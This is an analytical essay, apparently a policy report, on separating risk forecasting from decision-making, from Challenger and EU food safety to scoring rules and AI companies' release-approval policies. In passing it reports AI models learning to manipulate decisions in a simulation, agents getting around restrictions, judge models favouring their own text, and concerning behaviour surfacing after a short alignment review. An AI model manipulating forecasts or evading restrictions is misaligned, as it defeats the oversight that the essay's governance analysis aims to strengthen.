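The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company changed its recommendation to support launching, and a seal failed when the shuttle launched the next day.

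The managers may not have known they were gambling. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in 1996 that NASA had gradually come to treat damaged seals as normal, because shuttles with damaged seals had returned safely. The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. In 2011 NASA analysts estimated that the risk on the early flights had been roughly 1 in 10.

NASA created a safety office at headquarters after Challenger, but the shuttle programme continued to pay for much of the work meant to check the programme. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 wanted an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would analyse risks and be the only body allowed to waive technical requirements, so much of the forecasting and deciding would stay together.

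### What the reforms separated

| Case | Who estimated the risk | Who decided | What the reform changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1974 | AEC staff and laboratories | AEC | Promotion moved to another agency |
| Offshore drilling, 2010–11 | MMS and oil companies | MMS | Revenue, leasing and safety went to different offices |
| 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Boeing, partly on the FAA's behalf | FAA | The FAA controlled Boeing's checks more closely |
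| Space shuttle, 1986 and 2003 | NASA, with its contractors | NASA | Safety staff became more independent of the shuttle programme |

These reforms mostly reduced the allocator's reasons to want a particular forecast, which could improve forecasts even when the same agency makes them. None of the reforms gave the forecast to one organisation and the decision to another, so they did not test whether a separate forecaster would do better.

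It is also hard to tell whether the reforms made anyone safer. The shuttle had two fatal accidents in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 that followed Columbia. The chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68% if the risk had stayed the same and about 82% if the reforms had halved it, so the clean record is only weak evidence that they worked.

Because reforms usually follow a disaster, the years before a reform nearly always look worse than the years after it. Agencies also tend to get more money, stricter rules and new leaders at the same time as the reform. The Interior Department created new bureaus, but it also strengthened standards for blowout preventers and increased inspections, so even a clear improvement would not show which change caused it. None of these cases had the random assignment that made the auditing trial in Gujarat convincing.

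### The Red Book's case for one organisation with two steps

Americans argued more directly about separating forecasts from decisions around 1980, when agencies were deciding which possible carcinogens to restrict. Critics accused the agencies of skewing their estimates to justify decisions they already preferred. A bill in Congress would have sent disputed scientific questions to a council of 15 full-time scientists, whose answers would have bound the agencies. An industry group proposed a similar panel whose advice agencies could try to rebut.

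Congress asked for independent advice, and the National Research Council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Its definitions of risk assessment and risk management are still standard. Risk assessment is the use of available facts to describe how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management is the process of weighing possible responses and choosing one, based on the assessment as well as costs, politics and engineering.

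A full assessment has four steps. Assessors ask whether a chemical causes a particular harm, how the chance of harm changes with the dose, and how much of the chemical people encounter. They then combine the answers into a description of the risk and its uncertainty.

These steps involve more judgement than they seem to. Suppose 10% of rats develop tumours at 1,000 times the dose people receive. If risk rises in proportion to the dose, the human risk is 1 in 10,000. If it rises with the square of the dose, the risk is 1 in 10 million. The results may fit both assumptions, but a regulator that acts on risks above 1 in a million would restrict the chemical only under the first. Choosing the more cautious assumption is partly a decision about which mistake would be worse.

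The National Research Council called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to settle them in advance through common guidelines. A forecaster who has to use the same assumption for every chemical cannot pick a different one to get a convenient answer for a particular chemical. AI companies could similarly decide, before testing a model, how to turn its test results into an estimate of real-world risk.

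The Red Book also recommended that agencies write down each major assessment before deciding what to do, and have outside scientists review it. Agencies would not have to follow the reviewers' opinions, but they would have to respond to serious criticism. The National Academies committee behind the book expected much of the benefit to come before the review began, because assessors who expect scrutiny take more care. Berg's bank seems to have benefited from its risk managers in the same way.

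The committee nevertheless opposed moving risk assessment to a separate organisation. Its main reason was that poor estimates came mostly from a lack of data, which reorganisation would not supply. It also thought a separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and that moving the work would cause disruption for uncertain gains. Regulators would still need their own scientists to interpret the results.

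This advice rested on little evidence. The National Academies committee compared agencies with different degrees of separation and found no sign that any structure produced better assessments. It noticed delays and poor communication where the assessors worked for a different organisation. But it acknowledged that data were sparse, and it relied heavily on its members' experience. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for or against separation.

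One of its examples shows that agencies may share a forecast and still make different decisions. In 1980 a panel of 16 government scientists examined formaldehyde for four agencies and concluded that inhaling it caused cancer in animals. The consumer safety agency banned a type of insulation that contained it. The environmental and workplace safety agencies declined to act, and the food and drug agency considered exposure from its products too low to matter. The agencies dealt with different exposures and laws, and an election had changed the government's attitude to regulation, so they could reach different decisions without disputing the science.

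### Europe's separate food assessor

The European Union put forecasting and allocation in separate institutions after the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. Britain's agriculture ministry had been responsible for both supporting farmers and protecting consumers, though it consulted outside forecasters. In 1989 a group of scientists led by Richard Southwood judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. In 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans. A public inquiry later found that people had cited the group's provisional opinion as though it were a scientific certainty.

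The crisis also damaged trust in the European Commission, the EU's executive. Members of the European Parliament accused it of putting the beef market before public health. A 2002 law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks, while the Commission and member governments continued to decide what to allow. The Commission had argued that handing decisions to an unelected agency would weaken democratic accountability.

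EFSA usually takes its questions from the Commission, though it can also choose its own, and a panel of outside scientists answers them in published opinions. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that want approval, so even an independent assessor depends on interested parties for data. Since 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission before those studies start, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result or repeat a test until the product passes.

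### The wrong question, hidden values and blame

Critics of separation worry that assessors who work apart from the allocator won't answer the questions the allocator needs answered. A regulator choosing among three exposure limits needs an estimate of the risk under each, and may think of a fourth limit halfway through. The Red Book committee wanted assessors and regulators to keep talking for this reason. EFSA's practice suggests that they can do so through written questions without reporting to the same boss. Combining the roles doesn't guarantee that assessors will address the right question either, since MMS held both roles and still concentrated on the most likely large spill instead of the worst one.

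Delay is harder to avoid. EFSA's reassessment of the weedkiller glyphosate took longer than planned, so in 2022 the Commission extended the existing approval by a year. The danger of a late forecast depends on whether the product can be sold in the meantime. Glyphosate stayed on sale, but an AI model that needed approval before release would stay off the market, and its maker would bear the losses from the delay.

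Another objection is that separation can make value judgements look like science. In 2023 EFSA set the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics, at 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. Germany's federal risk assessment institute, also separate from the regulators who make decisions, proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. The two bodies disagreed about which studies and effects to rely on and how to handle uncertainty. The gap is as large as the one between NASA's managers and engineers, although neither body had a product to sell. A large gap between two forecasts therefore does not by itself show that the forecasters' interests shaped one of them.

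The Red Book committee argued that moving an assessment elsewhere also moves these judgements to people who may be less accountable for them. Separation can at least expose the judgements if each body publishes its reasoning. The bisphenol A dispute was public, and anyone could see which assumptions produced the difference, whereas disagreements inside a single agency may never become visible.

Separation may also let everyone avoid blame. In 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern with glyphosate, though it listed gaps in the data. The member governments did not reach the required majority for or against renewing the approval, so the Commission renewed it for ten years. EFSA could say it had only assessed the risk, the Commission could say it had followed the science, and the governments that abstained could say they had not voted for renewal.

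But a single agency can make responsibility unclear too, because outsiders often can't tell whether it misjudged the danger or accepted too much of it. A written forecast helps them find out, even if the same agency makes the decision. The FAA documented its estimate of 15 more crashes separately from its decision to keep the 737 MAX flying, so congressional investigators could see that its leaders had received a warning and let the planes fly anyway.

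## Scoring and using independent forecasts

A forecaster who works for a separate organisation still needs a reason to be accurate. In Gujarat, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from an independent spot check. The usual equivalent for forecasts is a scoring rule, a formula that sets the forecaster's reward based on the forecast and the outcome.

### Paying for an honest probability

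Scoring rules began with Glenn Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). The simplest version of Brier's quadratic score is:

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The score is 1 minus the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain scores 0.96 if the day is dry and 0.36 if it rains. If the forecaster believes 20%, saying so scores 0.84 on average, while saying 10% would score 0.83 and saying 0% would score 0.80. A false report always lowers the average score by the square of its distance from the forecaster's belief, so an honest report scores best. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. Many obvious formulas lack this property.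 For example, if the distance were not squared, the same forecaster would do best to say 0%.

Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to score than forecasts of rain. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.4% lowers their expected score by 0.006 squared, or 0.000036. If a perfect score were worth $1 million, the lie would cost $36 on average. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that the quadratic rule can be very far from the best available incentive, so a better formula might help, but it would not make up for the lack of observed outcomes. Across 100 model releases, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 37% if each release carries a 1% risk and 67% if each carries a 0.4% risk. Even a clean record that long would be weak evidence for the lower figure.

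### When a warning stops the release

Scoring rules also assume that somebody observes the outcome whatever the forecast. Release approval often breaks this assumption, because a forecast of high risk stops the release and nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

Suppose a company that releases a model only if the estimated risk is below 0.5% hires an outside forecaster. The company pays the forecaster the quadratic score if it releases the model and nothing if it doesn't. The forecaster believes the risk is 1%. An honest report stops the release and earns 0. A report of 0.4% gets the model released and earns about 0.99 on average, because a catastrophe is still unlikely. The payment scheme therefore gives the forecaster an interest in the release that it didn't have before.

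A flat fee for stopped releases would fix the problem in this example if it were set at 0.995, the average score of an honest forecaster who believes the risk is exactly 0.5%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% then earns 0.995 by saying so and 0.990 by lying. One who believes it is 0.3% earns 0.997 by saying so and 0.995 by raising a false alarm. If the fee were only 0.98, the forecaster would gain by getting models released at risks up to about 2%. If it were above 1, the forecaster would do best to get every release stopped.

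Whoever sets the fee can therefore bias the forecast. On a contract that pays $100,000 for a perfect score, the lie costs the forecaster only about $500, and the hope of another contract could easily be worth more. The forecaster also earns the same fee for reporting 1% or 50%, so the scheme doesn't reward accuracy about the most dangerous models.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Acting on a forecast can make it look wrong. Suppose hackers have a 20% chance of breaking into a company's systems this year. If the company hears a forecast of 10% or more, it will repair the weakness and cut the risk to 2%. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast of 10% or more lowers the risk to 2%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 20%. A forecaster paid by the quadratic score would say 10%, the lowest forecast that triggers the repair.

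*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives inflation, crime and mortality as examples of outcomes that predictions can affect. Proper scoring rules give higher scores on average when events are easier to predict. A forecaster with enough influence can therefore raise its expected score by making events more predictable, even if doing so causes harm.

One remedy is to ask for decision-conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if the allocator makes a particular decision. The forecaster in the hacking example could then report 20% without the repair and 2% with it. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed collecting such forecasts through decision markets. Traders bet on the result of each option, and the organiser cancels bets on the options the allocator rejects.

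Chen and colleagues show how cancelling bets on the option not chosen can reward a trader for lying. In their example, a company will invest in either wind or solar power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader honestly reports both beliefs, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. The trader can instead correct the solar forecast and falsely claim that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 of a point.

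Even an honest conditional forecast may not tell the allocator what a decision would cause. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a party might win an election because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of the economy "if they win" does not show the effect of their victory. Similarly, AI companies probably delay the models that worry them most, so delayed models might cause more harm than others even if each delay reduced the harm.

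### Deciding at random now and then

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can reward honesty if the allocator gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts, and divides each score by the probability of choosing the option it took. They compare the allocator to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the less likely ones are worth more points.

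Suppose the company releases, at random, 1 in 100 of the models it would normally stop, and multiplies the forecaster's score by 100 when it does. A forecaster who honestly reports 1% is rarely paid, but the average payment is the same as if the company had released every model. The forecaster no longer gains anything by reporting 0.4%. Random decisions would also remove the flaw Alexander describes, since chance would determine which models the company delayed.

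This method requires the company to actually release some models it considers too dangerous. If a model has a 20% chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe, a 1-in-100 chance of release means an average loss of about $20 million. Making random releases rarer would reduce this loss, but the forecaster's pay would then depend on a huge multiplier that almost never applied. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random. No responsible official would decide by lottery whether to release a model that might kill millions of people. The method suits small decisions, such as choosing a few low-scoring records for a person to read.

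### Giving the forecaster a share of the result

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that random choice is hard to avoid with a single expert. If the allocator always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best decision.

The allocator can instead ask the expert to recommend an option, and pay according to how well it turns out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payments make the expert recommend the best option. They all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the allocator's project. The flat fee of 0.995 works for the same reason. Compared with a stopped release, the forecaster gains a little from a harmless release and loses about 199 times as much from a catastrophe. The company's stakes have the same ratio, since it could gain $50 million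 or lose $9.95 billion.

Such payments give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the expected value of the recommended option, but nothing more. In the release example, the allocator can work out the probability of catastrophe from that value because only two outcomes are possible. But a 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a 10% chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected cost, and the expert has no incentive to say which risk the model poses, even though anyone planning emergency services would want to know. The allocator also has to specify what every outcome is worth, which Hudson thinks is often too difficult.

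The shares must also be in the right project. Shares in an AI company would give the forecaster the company's bias, because outsiders suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. A share in the result for society would avoid this, but few forecasters could cover the losses. A share of 1 in 10,000 would earn $5,000 from a harmless release and lose $995,000 in a catastrophe. A forecaster with only $100,000 to lose would gain on average from any release with a risk of catastrophe below about 5%, ten times the company's limit.

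Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when an allocator consults several experts, none of them should be able to sell shares short. An expert who did so would profit if the project went badly, and might recommend a bad option on purpose.

Some forecasters already have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) presents scoring rules that compensate them for it. For example, an evaluator who expects $200,000 of further work if a model is released would receive $200,000 if it is not. The allocator would have to know the size of the stake, and compensating an AI company for a $50 million delay would be far too expensive. Chen and colleagues note that Boutilier's model assumes the decision does not affect the event that the expert predicts. That assumption fails here because releasing a model affects the chance of a catastrophe.

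### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson avoids both random decisions and shares by using at least two forecasters. With two, each earns their own score minus the other's. If both report 1%, both earn 0 whether or not the company releases the model, so neither has a reason to want the release. A forecaster who reports 0.4% to get the model released expects to score slightly worse than an honest rival.

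Hudson proved that this arrangement lets the allocator always take the option it prefers, and that no other way of scoring forecasters jointly does so. In a simple simulation, AI models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the decision. The training also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the allocator acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. Both assumptions are worrying when the decision is whether to release a dangerous model. Suppose one of two forecasters finds evidence that the risk is 20%, and the other misses it and reports 0.4%. An allocator who acts on the more favourable forecast would release the model despite the warning.

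If the allocator instead acts on the more alarming forecast, the scheme rewards the well-informed forecaster for hiding the danger. An honest warning would stop the release and earn that forecaster 0. Reporting 0.49% would let the release go ahead, and the forecaster could then expect to beat the other by a tiny margin. Averaging the two forecasts, which Hudson also analyses, creates a similar incentive when one forecaster knows more than the other.

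### Scoring smaller, more frequent events

Forecasters can also be scored on frequent events, such as how many times a company's AI agents will get around a restriction next month. Companies use many models internally before release, so some of these outcomes occur even if a forecast later stops the release. A forecaster could build up hundreds of scored forecasts in a year. A bad record on minor incidents would be a useful warning about the forecaster's estimates of catastrophic risk, though a good record would not prove those estimates reliable.

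The events being forecast need clear definitions, which take a lot of work to write for AI, as Sempere (2023) notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, suggested asking several overlapping questions about a vague idea and combining the answers. This helps but requires more questions.

Scoring a forecast also requires someone to decide whether an event counts. Della Penna (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that advice should influence the decision but "must not write its own answer key". For example, an evaluator who predicts few serious incidents should not help decide afterwards which incidents were serious.

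Della Penna also calculates how much such influence can matter. Suppose the verdict on an incident can change the evaluator's pay by $100,000, and the evaluator's own report can shift the chance of a favourable verdict by 3 percentage points. This can reduce the reward for honesty by up to twice 3% of $100,000, or $6,000. If the evaluator also gains $5,000 from a release, they are sure to earn more by being honest only if the reward for honesty was more than $11,000 before these two effects. Raising the pay for accuracy can outweigh the $5,000, but it also raises the value of influencing the verdict, so the only real solution to that problem is to prevent the evaluator from influencing it.

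### Whether independence brings accuracy

A forecaster with perfect incentives may still know too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

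Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Experts also made large mistakes. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

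In Todd's comparison, the people with the most to gain from AI predicted its progress better than people with little to gain. Knowing what their unreleased models could do probably gave them an advantage. But the comparison is about AI's abilities, which company leaders have a reason to exaggerate, whereas in a risk report they have a reason to understate the danger. Because progress was faster than almost anyone expected, leaders who exaggerated would also have looked insightful. Many of the questions depended on whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue, so the forecasters' many misses are closer to one large mistake than to dozens of separate ones. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

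Underestimating what AI can do is dangerous in oversight because safeguards may then be introduced too late. Independent forecasters can make this mistake even if they have no wish to please an AI company.

Financial stakes don't guarantee accuracy either. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) found that traders put some probability on cumulative case counts below the number already recorded, which was impossible. More money might attract better traders, but it would also lead to larger bets on the outcomes that public health officials are trying to prevent. A large market in AI disasters would have the same drawback.

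### AI systems as independent forecasters

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, while AI systems can now forecast ordinary questions about as well as they can. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

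The choice of AI system matters, since a team of all 274 AI systems was about 12 points behind the professionals. Four of the ten professionals also outscored every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best people, having argued a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but Wilson's results support the same conclusion.

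Results on past questions deserve more suspicion than results from live contests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the model knows that the question already has an answer, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would only have turned 100 in 2026. Models may also copy human forecasts they find online. Even in a live contest, a forecaster can improve its chance of first place by betting everything on one scenario. An allocator should therefore be wary of hiring the winner of a single contest to estimate a catastrophic risk.

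Release decisions require conditional forecasts, and AI systems appear to be weaker at those. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers now use *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as humans do. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

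An AI forecaster may not be independent either. If it runs on one company's model, that company controls part of the forecaster judging its next release. Research cited by Della Penna found that language models used as judges favour text they recognise as their own.

### Forecasts that nobody uses

An accurate, independent forecast can't improve allocation if the allocator ignores it. In a four-year tournament run with the US Director of National Intelligence, trained forecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts by 30%. *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny, 2022) describes a later study of this tournament and a similar one, which found that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts.

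Spokojny doubts that publishing more forecasts would help, because officials can pick the ones that support what they already believe. Officials could instead propose several options for a decision they face and ask forecasters how likely each is to succeed. For an AI model, the options might be to release it now, release it after three more months of testing, or release it only to a few customers. Spokojny warns that officials might resent the interference, that the process would be slower, and that nobody has rigorously studied how well these conditional forecasts work in policymaking.

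A rule can also require the allocator to respond to the forecast. The Red Book recommended that agencies answer serious criticism of their risk assessments, and Charnock and colleagues want AI companies to explain why they reject important recommendations. A company could satisfy a weak version of this duty with a paragraph saying that it had considered the forecast. A stricter version would require the company to state its own probability before it decides, and to say which of the outside forecaster's assumptions it rejects. A company that answered an estimate of 1% with 0.3% would have to defend the difference. If it also gave probabilities for more frequent events, outsiders could score its forecasts alongside the independent ones.

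Making the allocator follow the forecast automatically would stop forecasts from being ignored, but it would also give the forecaster the most power to steer the decision. The intelligence tournaments were probably easier to score fairly because officials were not acting on the forecasts. A duty to respond is a compromise, since the allocator has to take the forecast seriously but can still reject it.

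## Who assesses risk and who approves release inside AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy describing who inside the company judges the risk from a new model and who approves its release. Anthropic's policy is the most detailed.

### Anthropic's approval steps

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, sets out four steps for producing each report.

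1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, read the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate, and they also decide on development and release.
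4. They send their decisions, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

The executives who make the decision therefore don't draft the forecast, but they do have the final say over it. If the drafters estimated a risk at 1% and the two executives found 0.4% more convincing, these steps would not prevent the executives from sending the draft back. The board and the Trust could notice, though, because they receive the internal criticism as well as the final report.

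The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and, together with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust. So the same two people judge the forecast, make the decision and draft the rules for both steps.

Anthropic has some protection against the pressure to please a boss. Its first attempt at such a report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out with a separate internal review signed by two other employees, who put their reputations behind it. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance saw the full text of each report. Now at least 200 employees see it without redactions. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in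 public.

The board and the Trust must approve the risk report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers pose anyway. Suppose rivals' models already carry a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and Anthropic's would raise the total to 3.1%. The extra 0.1 percentage points might look acceptable even though the total does not. Every company can make the same argument about its own small addition, so it makes sense to require approval from people further from the decision. But the requirement applies only when this reasoning plays "a major role", which the policy does not define.

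### Models in use before the report

Anthropic publishes risk reports on a regular schedule, so it makes many decisions between them. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model. If it uses a model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks. Staff can therefore work with such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about it.

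The review before internal use can be very short. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a 24-hour alignment review before Anthropic's staff got wider access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model's most concerning behaviour emerged only later.

Anthropic took more care with a later model, which it calls Model 2 and has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It first used Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. The review before that was still brief, involved mostly discussions among senior people, and relied largely on tests of earlier versions of the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the review but suggests that the main review should perhaps happen before internal use, because internal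 use may pose the greatest danger. To do a thorough review that early, the company would have to hold back a useful model while it gathered evidence.

### When outside review becomes compulsory

Anthropic must have an outside organisation review a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions meet the second condition. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is.

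A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a normal year in which more computing power and better methods together multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9. At double the pace, the multiplier would be 81, because one year would bring two years' progress.

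Anthropic reworded this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, AI could speed up research a great deal without a model qualifying. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI brought it back to the old pace, the threshold would not be crossed because the overall trend had not accelerated. This is a defensible way to define runaway progress, but it also postpones compulsory outside review of Anthropic, which wrote the definition.

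Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers need relevant expertise, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Their organisation also should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

Even a compulsory review would come after the two executives have approved the report. Reviewers receive it within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it is working toward having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

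The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when Anthropic published it, as thezvi notes. METR staff reviewed one section anyway. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

### From preset thresholds to case-by-case argument

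The first version of the policy, from September 2023, tied fixed sets of safeguards to capability levels and specified many of the tests in advance. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and keep a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in training scale. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped most of these specifics and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It explained that preset tests might miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

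One advantage of the old rules was that they were precise enough to make even minor lapses easy to recognise. Looking back at its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that one round of testing had been three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It is much harder to tell whether someone has breached a duty to make a strong argument.

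By February 10, 2026, Anthropic was finding its remaining thresholds hard to apply. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the lists of required safeguards for future models with a general standard that a developer should be able to make a strong argument, for each kind of danger, that its models will not cause a catastrophe.

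Anthropic previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did, but it no longer makes that promise. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. It therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

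Anthropic still promises to delay development and release under certain conditions. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Both promises depend on Anthropic's judgement about its models and on what it knows about its rivals. It can also choose to pause at any other time.

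In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *joanv's shortform* points out that version 3.0 took effect on February 24, the day Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. This may be a coincidence, since a complete rewrite presumably took a long time. But in May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its next level of security, Anthropic similarly narrowed the list of attackers that level had to withstand.

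These changes may each have been sensible. The concern is that a company is most likely to find a rule unreasonable when the rule is about to hurt its interests. thezvi therefore wants companies to honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it is harmless in a particular case, and to require much stronger reasons for changing a rule while a decision is pending. But thezvi also accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, and thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good release decisions, given what they knew.

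### Fixing the rule before seeing the result

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with clinical trials. A researcher who measures ten outcomes and then chooses which to emphasise can often make a treatment seem to work. Since about 2000, American researchers have had to register many trials and name the main outcome before they know the results.

In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large US government-funded heart disease trials from before and after the introduction of trial registration. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed over those years, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat. But the drop is very large, and the researchers in the earlier trials were mostly respected scientists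 who presumably believed their results.

An AI company could also commit to a response before it tests a model. Anthropic already has a suitable measure in CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems its researchers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic could promise now that any model scoring at least 85% will get an outside review, whatever its staff think of the score by then.

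A single score is too crude to decide a release on its own. The test excludes tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, and a model might reach 85% yet lack the judgement of a senior researcher. If the score triggered only a review, a false alarm would take up a few weeks of a reviewer's time. If it blocked the release, a false alarm could cost the company tens of millions of dollars, and the company would have a strong reason to rewrite the rule. Preset thresholds are therefore easier to keep when crossing one leads to more scrutiny instead of an automatic ban.

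### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework divides the roles a little more clearly. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees then judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in any of these areas and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

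This gives OpenAI an identifiable forecaster whose opinion is separate from the decision. But the company's leaders appoint the group's members and can reject its advice. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, say so publicly and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Like Anthropic, OpenAI does not want to be bound by a rule that its competitors ignore.

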